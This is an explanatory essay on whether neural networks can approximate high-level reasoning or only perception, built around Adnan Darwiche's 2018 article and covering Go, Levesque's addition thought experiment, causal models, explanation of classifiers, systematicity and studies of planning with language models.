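# Can neural networks approximate high-level reasoning, or only perception?

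## The question and its basic terms

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by fitting the function to data. During the 2010s, networks became the standard tool for recognizing objects in photographs and words in speech, tasks that most people would call perception. It was much less clear whether the same method could handle reasoning, such as planning several moves ahead or working out what follows from a set of facts. Adnan Darwiche, who leads a research group on automated reasoning at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), addressed that question in an article for *Communications of the ACM*, a monthly computing magazine. The article was the cover feature of the October 2018 issue, according to UCLA Samueli's *Whereto AI?* (2018), a notice from the university's engineering school.

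The question arose from a disagreement over what to call deep learning, the study of networks with many layers. Darwiche had suggested, half seriously, renaming it "learning approximations of cognitive functions". He defined a cognitive function as any relationship between inputs and outputs that people usually associate with cognition, such as the mapping from an audio signal to words, or from words to some meaning. Some colleagues replied that "perception functions" would be a better name, since the successes so far were in instinctive tasks like vision and language processing. They had a point, because people don't usually think of turning sound into words as thinking.

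Darwiche accepted the colleagues' account of the successes but not the limit it implied. He replied that nothing known at that stage prevented functions from giving reasonable approximations to higher-level tasks. His example was Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Researchers had already built networks that chose Go moves on their own, though these were weaker than hybrid systems, which combine learned functions with an explicit procedure such as search. AlphaGo, the program from the company DeepMind that had beaten a world champion, was a hybrid. Darwiche also allowed that, even with more data and computing power, functions of practical size might fail to approximate a wide enough class of cognitive tasks, in which case they would remain associated with perception.

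Darwiche added this exchange late. In the July 2017 draft of *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, Darwiche (2017) already wondered whether a strong Go function could be small enough to store and to learn, but the passage on perception functions appears only in the later article. Some smaller edits are consistent with this addition. The draft describes networks as reproducing abilities "associated with cognition", which the article changes to "perception or cognition". This looks like a concession to the same critics, although Darwiche does not say so. The draft also allowed that a competitive Go function might be built "purely from data", and the article dropped those three words. The deletion matters because a network can learn from games that a search program has played, and it is debatable whether such a network comes purely from data.

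### Functions and models

Darwiche illustrates the two approaches with a photograph of a dog and a hat. The task is to name both objects and mark where they are.

In the model-based approach, a programmer represents knowledge about things such as dogs and hats, and the program reasons with that knowledge to reach its answer. The main tools are logic and probability. The founders of AI had roughly this approach in mind, and most scientists outside the field would expect an intelligent program to work this way.

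The function-based approach treats the photograph as a long list of numbers, one or more for each pixel, and looks for a function that turns those numbers into the right labels. Someone collects many correctly labeled photographs and fits the function to them. A student who draws a line through measured points in a physics lab does the same thing with one input and one output. Darwiche adds the condition that a computer must be able to evaluate the function efficiently, so that getting from input to output requires no reasoning. The approach was earlier called "model-blind". Darwiche (2017) replaced that name with "function-based" in the April lecture slides *On Model-Based vs Model-Blind Approaches to Artificial Intelligence*.

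The two approaches differ in what a program does when it answers a question, not in whether it learns or people write it by hand. Darwiche points out in a footnote to the draft that a program can learn the numbers in a model from data, or even the model's whole structure, and may still have to do complex reasoning each time someone wants an answer from it.

### Networks, training and the forward pass

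Scardapane (2024), in *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland*, an introduction to network design, describes learning as a search that starts with a program with many adjustable quantities, called parameters, and changes them until the program performs well enough. The program is usually written as y = f_θ(x), where x is the input, y is the output and θ (theta) is all the parameters together. For example, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) writes the network in the game-playing program AlphaZero as (p, v) = f_θ(s), where s is the position on the board, p gives a probability for each possible move, and v is an estimate of how the game will end.

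A network small enough to check by hand takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of them 0 or 1:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

If exactly one input is 1, then h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, so y = 1. If both are 1, then h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, so y = 0. If both are 0, then h₁, h₂ and y are all 0. The network therefore computes "one or the other, but not both". Changing the −2 in the last line to −1 keeps the same layout but produces a different function, whose output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1. The network is called a "parameterized function" because numbers like this one determine which function the layout computes. Large networks have millions, billions or even trillions of such numbers.

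A forward pass is one evaluation of the network, from input to output, which here means working through the three lines once. In an ordinary network, the amount of arithmetic depends on the size of the network and of the input, not on the difficulty of the problem. A Go network does as much arithmetic for a position with one obvious move as for one that would keep a professional busy for half an hour. Some systems run many passes in a row. A language model runs one for each word or piece of a word it produces, so a long answer can take thousands. Darwiche's condition that evaluation should need no reasoning seems meant for single evaluations, and it is not obvious how to apply it to a function that keeps receiving its own output as input.

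Training is the process that sets the parameters. Suppose the small network starts with −1 in its last line and the goal is "one or the other, but not both". On the input (1, 1) the output is 1 and should be 0. The squared error, (1 − 0)² = 1, measures how bad this is. By calculus, the error changes with the parameter at a rate of 2 × (1 − 0) × h₂ = 2. The rate is positive, so lowering the parameter lowers the error. A step of 0.1 times the rate takes the parameter from −1 to −1.2, and the output falls from 1 to 0.8. More such steps bring the parameter close to −2.

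For a full network the rule is

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where L is the average error over a batch of examples, ∇L (the gradient) is the list of its rates of change, one for each parameter, and η (eta) is the size of the step. Getting billions of rates of change sounds hopeless, but there is an efficient method, which *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2025) sets out. The forward pass stores all its intermediate values, and then a single backward pass carries the derivative of the error from the output back towards the inputs. The cost grows roughly in line with that of the forward pass, which is a large part of why training big networks is feasible at all.

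### Search, reinforcement learning and playing strength

Search is a program outside the network that generates possible continuations, evaluates them and compares them before acting. Suppose a player has two candidate moves, A and B, and a network that estimates the player's chance of winning from any position. The estimate is 0.7 after A and 0.6 after B, so a player using only these estimates picks A. A search program also generates the opponent's replies. Say the strongest reply to A lowers the estimate to 0.2, while the strongest reply to B lowers it to 0.5. A good opponent will find these replies, so A is worth about 0.2 and B about 0.5, and the program plays B. Both choices use the same network, but the search program calls it more often and adds a procedure for using the results.

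This procedure is called minimax. It assumes that the opponent will make the best reply, and it is much older than deep learning. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that AlphaGo's search used networks both to evaluate positions and to select moves. This use of networks within a search is the main reason Darwiche refuses to call AlphaGo a neural network.

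Reinforcement learning is a way to train when nobody can supply the correct answers. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets it up as an agent that interacts with an environment. The agent has a policy π, a rule that picks an action a in each situation s, and it collects rewards R. The goal is a policy that makes the expected total reward as large as possible:

V_π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

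where s₀ is the starting situation, T is the last step, and E means the average over everything that might happen under the policy. In a board game the reward can be as sparse as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with nothing in between. No one tells the program which of its moves was the good one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares this to a child learning to ride a bicycle, who gets no theory of balance and has to try things, fall and adjust.

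Search and reinforcement learning often appear in the same program and are easy to confuse. Reinforcement learning sets the program's parameters, whereas search, in the sense above, is a way of choosing moves once the parameters are set. A network trained by reinforcement learning can choose each move in one forward pass, without search. Darwiche lists minimax, evaluation functions, learning from self-play and reinforcement learning together as older techniques in AlphaGo, and as reasons why the program is not a single learned function. Only the techniques that the program still needs while it plays should count in deciding whether a compact Go function exists.

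To compare players with and without search one needs a measure of strength, and the usual one is the Elo rating, which DeepMind (2017) also used for its Go programs. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

with 1 for a win and ½ for a draw. For D = 200 this gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)) = 1 / 1.316, or about 0.76. Over a hundred games the stronger player should collect about 76 points. The official conversion table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), has the same 0.76 for a difference of 200. Only differences carry meaning, and only among players whose ratings come from the same pool of games, so a Go program at 3,000 and a chess player at 2,800 have nothing to say about each other.

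### Size, learning and accuracy

Every behaviour, intelligent or not, is a function from inputs to outputs. Darwiche says this, and adds that researchers have known for decades that neural networks are expressive enough to capture any such function. So "can a network reason?" is a poor question if it only means "does some function exist that gives the right answers?", because the answer is trivially yes. The dispute is over whether the function is small enough, whether anyone can find it, and how closely it must match the behaviour. Darwiche states the first two as the key questions and discusses accuracy later. The reply to the colleagues then combines all three in a single phrase about functions of practical size and "reasonable approximations", but it helps to keep them separate.

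Each of the 361 points on a Go board is empty, black or white, so there are 3³⁶¹ arrangements, or about 10¹⁷², counting the illegal ones. A table with the best move for every arrangement would be an almost perfect Go function (a rule against repeating positions complicates things slightly), but it would be too large ever to store. A usable Go function has to be enormously smaller than the table and still agree with it nearly everywhere that matters, and it is not obvious in advance that such a function exists. The problem may be worse for behaviour in general, since what a person does can depend on a whole life history, and Darwiche notes that the function might then have no bound on its size. A "practical" function is one small enough to store, train and evaluate with the data and computers available at the time, so a function that was out of reach in 2018 may be within reach now.

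Even if a compact function exists, training may fail to find it. Darwiche mentions a March 2017 talk, "Failures of Deep Learning", which presented very simple functions that current training methods fail to learn. Some researchers dismissed the result on the grounds that these functions had no practical significance. They may be right, but their objection assumes that we already know what the functions behind cognition look like. Training can also fail less visibly. Scardapane warns that modern networks are large enough to memorize all their training data. A network that did this would be a look-up table, perfect on the training examples but useless on new inputs. In practice, trained networks usually do much better than that.

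Whether a system is accurate enough depends on who is using it. Darwiche's example is machine translation. Early researchers measured how far a system fell short of 100 percent, because their main customers were intelligence agencies and a mistranslation could set off a political crisis. Someone who wants the gist of a French web page is happy with anything well above zero, so the same function can satisfy that reader and still fail the agency. Darwiche had already noted in his slides that researchers needed to know what happens to these functions when the measures of success get stricter.

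The Go networks of 2018 show why the separation is useful. They lost to hybrids, for at least three possible reasons. Perhaps no function of practical size plays at that level. Perhaps one does, but training had not found it yet. Or perhaps the networks already approximated good play quite well by the standards of a strong amateur, but were being compared with a system that beats champions. We cannot distinguish between these explanations from the loss alone. A win would have been more informative, because a network that matches the hybrid must be small enough, learned, and accurate enough. But it would have shown this only for Go at that level of play. Darwiche does not say how many such tasks would make up a "wide enough class".

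## The case that reasoning needs explicit models

On the models-needed view, learned functions of practical size can handle perception, but reasoning needs explicit models, usually combined with learned functions. Darwiche leans towards this view without quite committing to it. His article collects several arguments for it, and other researchers have made more, some of them thirty years earlier.

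### More cases than any table can hold

In *The Book of Why*, Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA known for work on causal reasoning, compares a navigation system that reasons with a map to one that gives only a list of left and right turns. Both can get a driver home until roadworks close a street, when only the system with the map can work out a detour. Darwiche reads the comparison as a contrast between a model (the map) and a function (the list of turns).

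Storing a separate list for each combination of closed streets would fix this, but Pearl objects that there are too many combinations. A function of bounded size cannot store an answer for every contingency. A small town with 30 streets, each open or closed, would need 2³⁰ lists, about 1.07 billion, for each start and destination. With 300 streets, it would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A map needs only one more line for each added street, and the method for finding a route on it doesn't grow at all.

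Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, gave a cleaner example in his 2009 paper *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*. The paper challenges a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. Levesque replaces Chinese with addition so that he can say exactly what the book must contain. The person in the room can't add, but receives messages with twenty ten-digit numbers and has to send back their sum.

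Book A is a table. It has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number, each with ten billion sections for the second number, and so on, twenty levels deep. That makes (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. Levesque allows for 10¹⁰⁰ atoms, and the usual estimate for the observable universe is nearer 10⁸⁰. The order of the numbers doesn't matter, so the table could be shortened, but only by a factor of at most 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, which leaves some 4 × 10¹⁸¹ entries. Storing only part of the table wouldn't help. A table with 10²⁰ entries, close to the limit of what anyone could build in 2009, would have a 10⁻¹⁸⁰ chance of containing a random list.

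Book B is a pamphlet with a 10-by-10 table of the sums of single digits and a few short procedures for adding a digit to a running total, working down a column, and carrying to the next one. The person can follow these procedures without knowing that the marks are numbers. Adding one digit takes three look-ups, and there are ten columns of twenty digits, so the whole sum takes 600 look-ups.

So memorizing answers is hopeless for a task that fits on one sheet of paper, while a procedure is tiny. But a network is not a table. A network of practical size might contain something like Book B, just as a route-finding function might take the closed streets as part of its input and compute a detour. Levesque's own conclusion helps this reply. He argues against Searle that once size has ruled out a table, whatever still gets the sums right must take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the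 results together, and that we would call this adding. If he is right, a compact network that adds reliably is not faking it. The combinatorial argument therefore rules out one way of building the function, and leaves open whether training finds a better one. (How much of a procedure fits into a single forward pass is a separate matter, on which there are proofs.)

Errors in long addition give some evidence of what networks learn in training. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested language models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on adding pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits. The models were asked for just the sum, on a hundred pairs of each length. Accuracy fell well below 100 percent as the numbers got longer. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 62.9 percent of GPT-5's errors, 87.9 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In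 one, the model shifted one of the numbers sideways by a few digits. In the other, it got a carry wrong where a column adds up to exactly 9 or 10. In 11 + 19, for example, the right-hand column makes 10, and a model that fails to carry the 1 answers 20 instead of 30.

The carrying slips also look largely independent. If each borderline column goes wrong with probability p, a sum with n of them has no carrying errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About one column in five is borderline when the digits are random, so a fifty-digit sum has around ten, and a slip rate of 1 percent would make roughly one such sum in ten wrong. People who do long addition carelessly make errors like this. A missing entry in Book A would instead probably produce an answer unrelated to the right one.

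I would be cautious about drawing too much from this, since the same models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones, which is odd for anything that follows a procedure. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did much better than the others. It usually added the numbers by writing and running a few lines of Python, and its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from copying the result wrongly. A defender of the view that reasoning needs explicit models would say this illustrates their whole case, since the network had something like the procedure but became dependable only when the system wrote the procedure down and ran it.

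### Why the lever rises, and what happens if someone pinches the balloon

When someone asked Darwiche why a function wouldn't count as a model, he answered with the example of a small machine. A person blows air into a balloon, which raises a lever resting on it. If we measure the amount of air X and the height of the lever Y a few dozen times and fit a curve Y = f(X), the curve will predict the lever's height very well.

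The lever doesn't rise in proportion to the air. If the balloon stays roughly round, its volume grows with the cube of its width, so doubling the height takes about eight times the air. The fitted curve may have exactly this shape, but it can't explain why, because it contains nothing about volumes or rubber. It also can't predict what happens if someone pinches the balloon. Pinching isn't one of its inputs, so it gives the same height as before.

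Darwiche's other example, a fire alarm, shows more clearly where the missing information comes from. Suppose that in all of a building's records, the alarm sounded whenever there was a fire and never otherwise. A function that predicts the alarm from the fire then fits the data perfectly, but the records don't show whether the alarm reacts to heat or to smoke. The difference matters when a guest lights a cigarette in the living room. A person who knows that alarms detect smoke expects it to sound, even without ever having seen a smoker near one, while the function predicts silence because there is no fire.

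Pearl gave Darwiche a medical example. Knowing that a diet prevents heart disease by lowering cholesterol is more useful than knowing only that it prevents heart disease, because one can then look for drugs that also lower cholesterol.

Darwiche considers giving the function more inputs and better data, but thinks this would take a lot of resources. The alarm function would need smoke as an input and training examples that include smokers. Someone would also have to confirm, by experiment and not just observation, that smoke is the link between fire and alarm. Each further circumstance, such as a flat battery, an open window or burnt toast, adds an input and doubles the number of combinations.

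This limitation is real, but it partly applies to models too. Someone who builds a model of the alarm from the same records can't tell heat from smoke either. The model gives the right answer only because somebody who knew how alarms work built that knowledge in. Holding a cigarette under the alarm would settle the question whether one is building a model or fitting a function. Much of this argument is therefore about what the data contain, and it applies differently to a network that can act on its surroundings, or that was trained on the manual, than to one fitted to old records. The remaining advantage of models is that the single fact that the alarm detects smoke answers the questions about both the cigarette and the toast. A function gets the same benefit only if training happens to give it something equivalent.

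Darwiche's views on explanation shifted slightly between the article's 2017 draft and the published version. The draft says without qualification that models can answer "why" questions and functions cannot. The published version says that models are "more interpretable", and acknowledges a growing literature that explains functions by identifying the inputs that mattered. Darwiche contributed to that literature himself with *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, written with Andy Shih and Arthur Choi, which appeared in May 2018, five months before the article.

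The idea is that a classifier may be full of numbers inside and still compute a plain logical function. If its inputs and outputs are discrete, one can compile it into a logical circuit that gives the same answer on every input, and then reason about the circuit. Darwiche's survey *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) has a simple case. A classifier takes the results of a blood test, a urine test and a scan, computes the probability of pregnancy, and gives a positive answer if the probability passes a threshold. Compiled, it becomes

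positive = scan OR (blood AND urine)

For a patient who tested positive on all three, two minimal sets of results guarantee the answer: the scan alone, or the blood and urine tests together. Darwiche calls these sufficient reasons. Because they hold whatever the other results are, they also answer "what if" questions. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020), by Darwiche and Hirth, uses the same method to test counterfactual statements about a decision and to detect bias. If every sufficient reason for admitting a student includes coming from a rich town, a student with the same record from a poorer town would have been rejected.

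The method also works for some neural networks. One network told handwritten zeros from ones in 16-by-16-pixel images with 98.74 percent accuracy. For one image of a zero, the circuit showed that as long as three particular pixels stay white, the network classifies the image as a zero, whatever the other 253 pixels are. This explanation is exact but slightly alarming, because no person would recognize a zero that way. Two other networks told ones from twos with similar test accuracies, 98.18 and 96.93 percent, but flipping an answer took an average of 11.77 pixel changes in the first and only 3.62 in the second.

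This overturns the unqualified statement in the draft. For some functions, we can explain why they gave an answer and prove that the explanation is correct, which is more than most human experts offer. But the explanation is only about the function. *Three Modern Roles* separates reasoning about what a system has learned from the older goal of reasoning about the real world. With a compiled alarm predictor, we could prove that the fire input produced the prediction, but the predictor would still contain nothing about smoke. Darwiche adds that trained systems are now part of the real world, and that their inner workings are causal mechanisms that deserve study even when the systems don't capture the causes of what they predict.

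The other limit is size. The tutorial *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) extended the theory to features such as age that take more than two values. Zhang and Darwiche (2026), in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, compile classifiers with several output classes considerably faster than before. They also grant that methods which treat the classifier as a black box can scale better, but give approximate explanations without guarantees. Bayesian network classifiers and a 256-pixel digit reader are far smaller than a language model with billions of parameters.

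### Thoughts made of parts

An older argument comes from *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), in which the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that nobody can understand "John loves the girl" without also being able to understand "the girl loves John". They called this systematicity. It is easy to explain if a thought is built from parts, with places for a lover and a beloved that different people can fill, but harder if a mind is a network of associations, which could apparently learn either sentence without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that either networks have no such parts, and systematicity is an accident, or they do have them, and the network is merely the hardware on which a symbol system runs.

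The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that reasoning needs explicit models. In one of his examples, a simple network learns to copy binary numbers but is trained only on even ones, such as 0110 and 1010. When it is then given 0111 to copy, it tends to output 0110, while people who see the same examples answer 0111.

This happens because the training rule changes each connection in proportion to the input it carries. The last digit of an even binary number is always 0, so the connection from the last input digit to the last output digit never changes during training. The network also learns from every example that the last output should be 0. Marcus concludes that such networks learn relations between particular inputs and outputs, whereas people learn a rule with a variable: for any x, the answer is x.

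The network's answer is consistent with the examples, which also fit the rule "copy everything, and the last digit is 0". A simple fix is to use the same connections at every position. What the network learns from the first three digits then applies to the fourth, and it copies 0111 correctly. Vision networks have shared connections in this way for decades, and so do transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Marcus could answer, with some justification, that the designer has now built the rule in. But sharing connections adds much less structure than a model that represents facts and reasons with them.

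In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman and colleagues argue more broadly that people learn quickly because they build causal models out of reusable parts. One of their examples is the video game *Frostbite*, which a well-known network had practised for about 900 hours and the human players for about two. They also consider a change of goal, such as finishing with the lowest possible score. A person who knows the game can start losing on purpose, but the network needs new training because it has learned which moves lead to a high score.

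Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain why human minds are systematic, but Darwiche's question is whether a learned function can approximate reasoning. Their second option, a network that implements symbols, would arguably count as a success on that question if training produced the network. Lake has since supplied some of the best evidence that training can do this. Lake and Marco Baroni (2023), in *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-learning Neural Network*, tested people and a transformer on made-up words. If "dax" stands for a red circle, "lug" for a blue one, and "lug fep" for three blue ones, then "dax fep" should give three red ones. The network had trained on a stream of small languages in which the meanings kept changing, so it couldn't rely on memorizing them, and it was about as systematic as the people. It still failed on kinds of generalization that its training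 had not covered, such as longer outputs. The claim that ordinary networks cannot be systematic is now hard to defend, though they still don't seem to become so automatically.

### Joining functions to models

Darwiche concludes that the question is how to integrate and fuse functions with models, not which to choose. In *Three Modern Roles* he repeats this and explains that "fuse" means more than putting separate modules side by side in "modular harmony".

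*Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (Geffner, 2018) gives the most detailed account of why one would want both learners and solvers. Both turn an input x into an output f(x). Learners take the function-based approach. Solvers are not trained; they receive a description of a problem and compute f(x) for that problem alone. Hector Geffner, a researcher on automated planning, compares learners to what psychologists call System 1, the fast intuitive mind, and solvers to System 2, the slow deliberate one.

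A neural network called DQN and a planner called IW(1) play Atari video games about equally well. DQN needs a great deal of training, but then chooses its moves immediately. IW(1) needs no training, but has to search before each move, for about half a second in one version. It explores possible futures step by step and discards any state that has no new feature. The number of states it expands therefore grows in proportion to the number of features, whereas a full search would grow exponentially.

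Solvers are slow but general. A planner accepts any problem that someone can describe in its language, including problems unlike any it has handled before. In one case, a planner was given a single arrangement of blocks, in which a marker had to find a green block at an unknown place. It produced a controller with just two internal states that also works for any other number and arrangement of blocks, which no learner could produce from one example. But a solver needs someone to supply the model, and the problems are hard enough that the computing time can become enormous. Geffner therefore thinks that System 2 cannot work without System 1, whose quick judgements are needed to guide the search. His example of a good integration is AlphaZero, in which a network guides a search and then learns from the search's results.

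Geffner also argued that learners could not replace solvers because a neural network takes an input of fixed size. That is fine for a Go board, but a planner must accept problems of any size. He suspected that attention, a mechanism that lets a network draw on selected parts of a long input, would help more with carrying out a plan than with making one. The argument looks weaker now that language models routinely handle texts of very different lengths, though a network that accepts a long problem doesn't necessarily solve it.

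Seven years later, Geffner was training transformers himself. In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025) use STRIPS, a classical planning language that describes each action by what must be true before it and what it makes true or false. To stack block A on block B, for example, the gripper must hold A and B must be clear. Afterwards, A is on B, the gripper is empty and B is no longer clear. Without being given these rules, the networks had to predict whether each action in a sequence was possible given the ones before it. They were trained on 100,000 action sequences, with labels for which actions were possible and extra steps that gave the facts at the start and end of a sequence.

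One network had the form of STRIPS built into it, with an explicit slot for every condition and effect. Another was a fairly standard transformer with attention modified to favour the most recent relevant action. The transformer did better, and the paper suggests that the built-in structure may have made the other network harder to train. On sequences up to four times longer than those in training (twice as long in the maze problems), the modified transformer judged every action correctly in 96 to 99.9 percent of cases. Two ordinary transformers did so in 24 to 58 percent.

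The researchers then queried the trained networks about which facts held after each step and reconstructed the STRIPS rules from the outputs. With those rules, an ordinary planner solved all the test problems in four of the five domains and 98 percent in the fifth. This worked even for the ordinary transformers, as long as the researchers used short sequences for the reconstruction. So a network that made errors on long sequences had still learned enough to yield an essentially perfect model.

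Both sides can cite this result. In 2018 Geffner listed learning models from streams of actions as an open challenge, and here ordinary training does it with little built-in structure, which supports the function side. But a planner still does the planning, and the extracted rules were more reliable than the ordinary networks they came from. The extra steps also helped the modified transformer by giving it the vocabulary of facts in advance. In the alarm example, this would be like being told that smoke is one of the things to track.

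Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, argues more bluntly that language models can neither plan nor check plans on their own (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*). Claude 3 Opus, one of the best models of the time, solved 356 of 600 block-stacking problems. When the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, which makes no difference to a conventional planning program, it solved none. Checking its own answers made GPT-4 worse at graph colouring, where neighbouring points must get different colours, because it rejected correct answers.

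Their remedy is a loop in which the language model proposes a plan, external critics test it, and the language model uses their feedback to try again. The critics contain explicit models of the task, so any plan that passes is correct on everything they check, however unreliable the language model is. The critics can't guarantee that the loop will produce a good plan, because that depends on the language model's guesses. The language model also has other jobs, such as helping to write the rules that the critics apply. Kambhampati compares this to the expert systems of the 1980s, with the language model in place of the engineer who interviewed the experts.

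Apart from the test results, Kambhampati and colleagues argue from principle that a forward pass can't be real reasoning, because it takes the same amount of computation for easy and hard questions. The argument is less convincing for a model that writes at length before it answers, since it can use more passes on a harder problem. They reply in a footnote that this changes the original prompt. That may be true, but a person who works on scrap paper also adds to the original question, and is still reasoning.

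Later in 2024, Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that an early version of OpenAI's o1, which writes out long reasoning before answering, solved about 98 percent of the plain block problems and about 53 percent of the disguised ones. This undercut much of the evidence from the earlier tests. The argument about guarantees still held, because a planner would have solved every problem with provably correct plans. Kambhampati was still addressing guarantees in July 2026, in an invited talk called *On the Role of Verifiers and Thinking Traces in Reasoning Models*.

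Other planning researchers use the language model at an earlier stage. In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) dismiss both asking a model for a plan and coupling a model with a limited search as unsound and incomplete. They prefer to have the model write a solver for a whole family of problems. People or programs can verify the solver once, and after that it runs with little compute and little or no help from the language model.

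*Tycho* (2026) describes a system that builds a model of a game while playing it. The system plays the games of ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a player gets no instructions and has to find out the rules by trying things. It keeps a program meant to behave like the game, checks the program by replaying everything that has happened so far, and then searches it for a sequence of moves that completes the level. It makes the moves one at a time and continues with the plan only if the screen looks exactly as the program predicted, so an error in the program shows up at the first wrong prediction. According to the paper, the checking proves that the plan is consistent with the learned program, but the game may still do something that no one has seen yet.

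Guy Van den Broeck, a colleague of Darwiche's at UCLA, wants to integrate neural networks and symbolic reasoning more closely. In *Symbolic Reasoning about Large Language Models* (2025), he builds algorithms for logical and probabilistic reasoning directly into the architecture of language models, and reports state-of-the-art results in controlling the text they produce.

A sceptic can accept that all these systems work and still doubt that reasoning needs explicit models. Their success shows that models help, but a learned function might have managed without them, or might do so within two years. The learned function also does more in the newer hybrids. In 2018 Geffner argued that solvers need models, but mostly left it to people to provide them. When a language model writes the solver, the explicit part does the searching and provides the guarantees, but the network has inferred how the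 situation works, and the founders of AI would surely have counted that as part of reasoning.

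## The case that learned functions are enough

The functions-suffice view is that learned functions can handle reasoning as well as perception, without anyone building an explicit model. In the strong version, a network of practical size reads a problem and gives a good answer in a single forward pass. In the weak version, the function may run many times and use its own earlier output as input. Defenders of the view don't always say which version they mean. The difference matters because a success for the weak version can count against the strong one. If a network needs a thousand passes to solve a problem, it probably couldn't have solved it in one.

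### A tenth of a second

The best-known argument for the strong version starts from how slow the brain is. Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google, writes in his January 2015 essay *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning* that a human neuron fires at most about 100 times per second. That is about ten times in a tenth of a second, so anything a person does in that time takes about ten steps in a row, however many neurons work in parallel at each step. A network with ten layers also works in ten steps. If artificial neurons are roughly as capable as real ones, some large ten-layer network can do whatever a person does in a tenth of a second.

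This is a stronger claim than the universal approximation theorem, the formal version of Darwiche's point that some network can capture any behaviour, because the brain also puts an upper limit on the size of the network needed. The limit is high, since a human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, but it doesn't grow with the number of possible inputs the way Levesque's addition table does.

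Sutskever extends the argument to expertise. If even one person in the world can do a very complex task in a fraction of a second, he takes that as convincing evidence that a large network could do it too. In Go, which seems a natural case, strong players often see a good move as soon as they look at the board. Professionals still play better with an hour to think than when they have to move instantly. The argument therefore supports only the claim that a network could match a professional's instant play, which is roughly what the Go networks of 2018 did.

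A year later, Andrew Ng, then head of AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, gave business executives a similar rule of thumb in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (Ng, 2016). He wrote that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. His examples were spotting suspicious behaviour on security video, judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts. Ng also wrote that human intelligence does much more than turn an input into a quick response, though people sometimes cite his rule as a sign of confidence in neural networks. On reasoning, the rule is closer to the view of the colleagues who wanted to say "perception functions".

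Sutskever, the argument's best-known advocate, doesn't use it to show that one pass is enough for planning. In a 2015 interview with David Beyer, *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, he applied it only to perception problems such as vision and speech, and said that he had seen it in a paper from the early 1980s. This was probably a 1982 paper by Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard, who estimated that the brain has time for about a hundred steps during behaviour that takes a few hundred milliseconds. In a December 2024 talk, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI reasoning*, he called what happens in a tenth of a second intuition, and treated reasoning as a further ability that models were only starting to show.

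Its premise about neurons is also uncertain, as Sutskever said from the start. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London found that imitating one detailed simulated neuron from the cortex took a network of five to eight layers. Taken at face value, this means the argument needs fifty to eighty layers instead of ten. The extra depth hardly damages the argument, since researchers were training networks with over a hundred layers by the end of 2015, but the total size of the network would grow as well.

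A more serious gap is that training may never find the right settings, even if they exist. Sutskever found this with parity, the task of saying whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. For two bits, this is the "one or the other, but not both" function, which needs only a handful of parameters, and the network for longer strings isn't much more complicated. He managed to train networks on 25 and 29 bits, but never on 31. His explanation is that training first picks up the most obvious correlations, then builds on them to find subtler ones. Parity has no such correlations to start from, because knowing all the bits but one gives no information about the answer. It is hard to say in advance whether the functions behind reasoning are more like parity or more like vision, and Sutskever admits that one can't generally predict which problems a network will solve.

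### Doing the slow work beforehand

A Go professional can judge a position at a glance only because of years of slow study. This is an example of amortization, which means doing slow work in advance so that later answers are quick. In computing, a program does a slow calculation many times beforehand, and a function stores the results in a form that gives answers at once.

In one simple game, two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. With 21 stones, there are 223,317 ways for the game to go. A program that searches through all of them finds that the first player should take one stone. If it did the same for every pile from 1 to 40 and recorded the answers, it could look up the right move for those piles instead of searching again. The right move is always the remainder when the pile is divided by 4, and if there is no remainder,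 every move loses against good play. A function fitted to the 40 answers might learn this pattern. It would then also be right for a pile of 1,000, where trying every line of play would take longer than the age of the universe.

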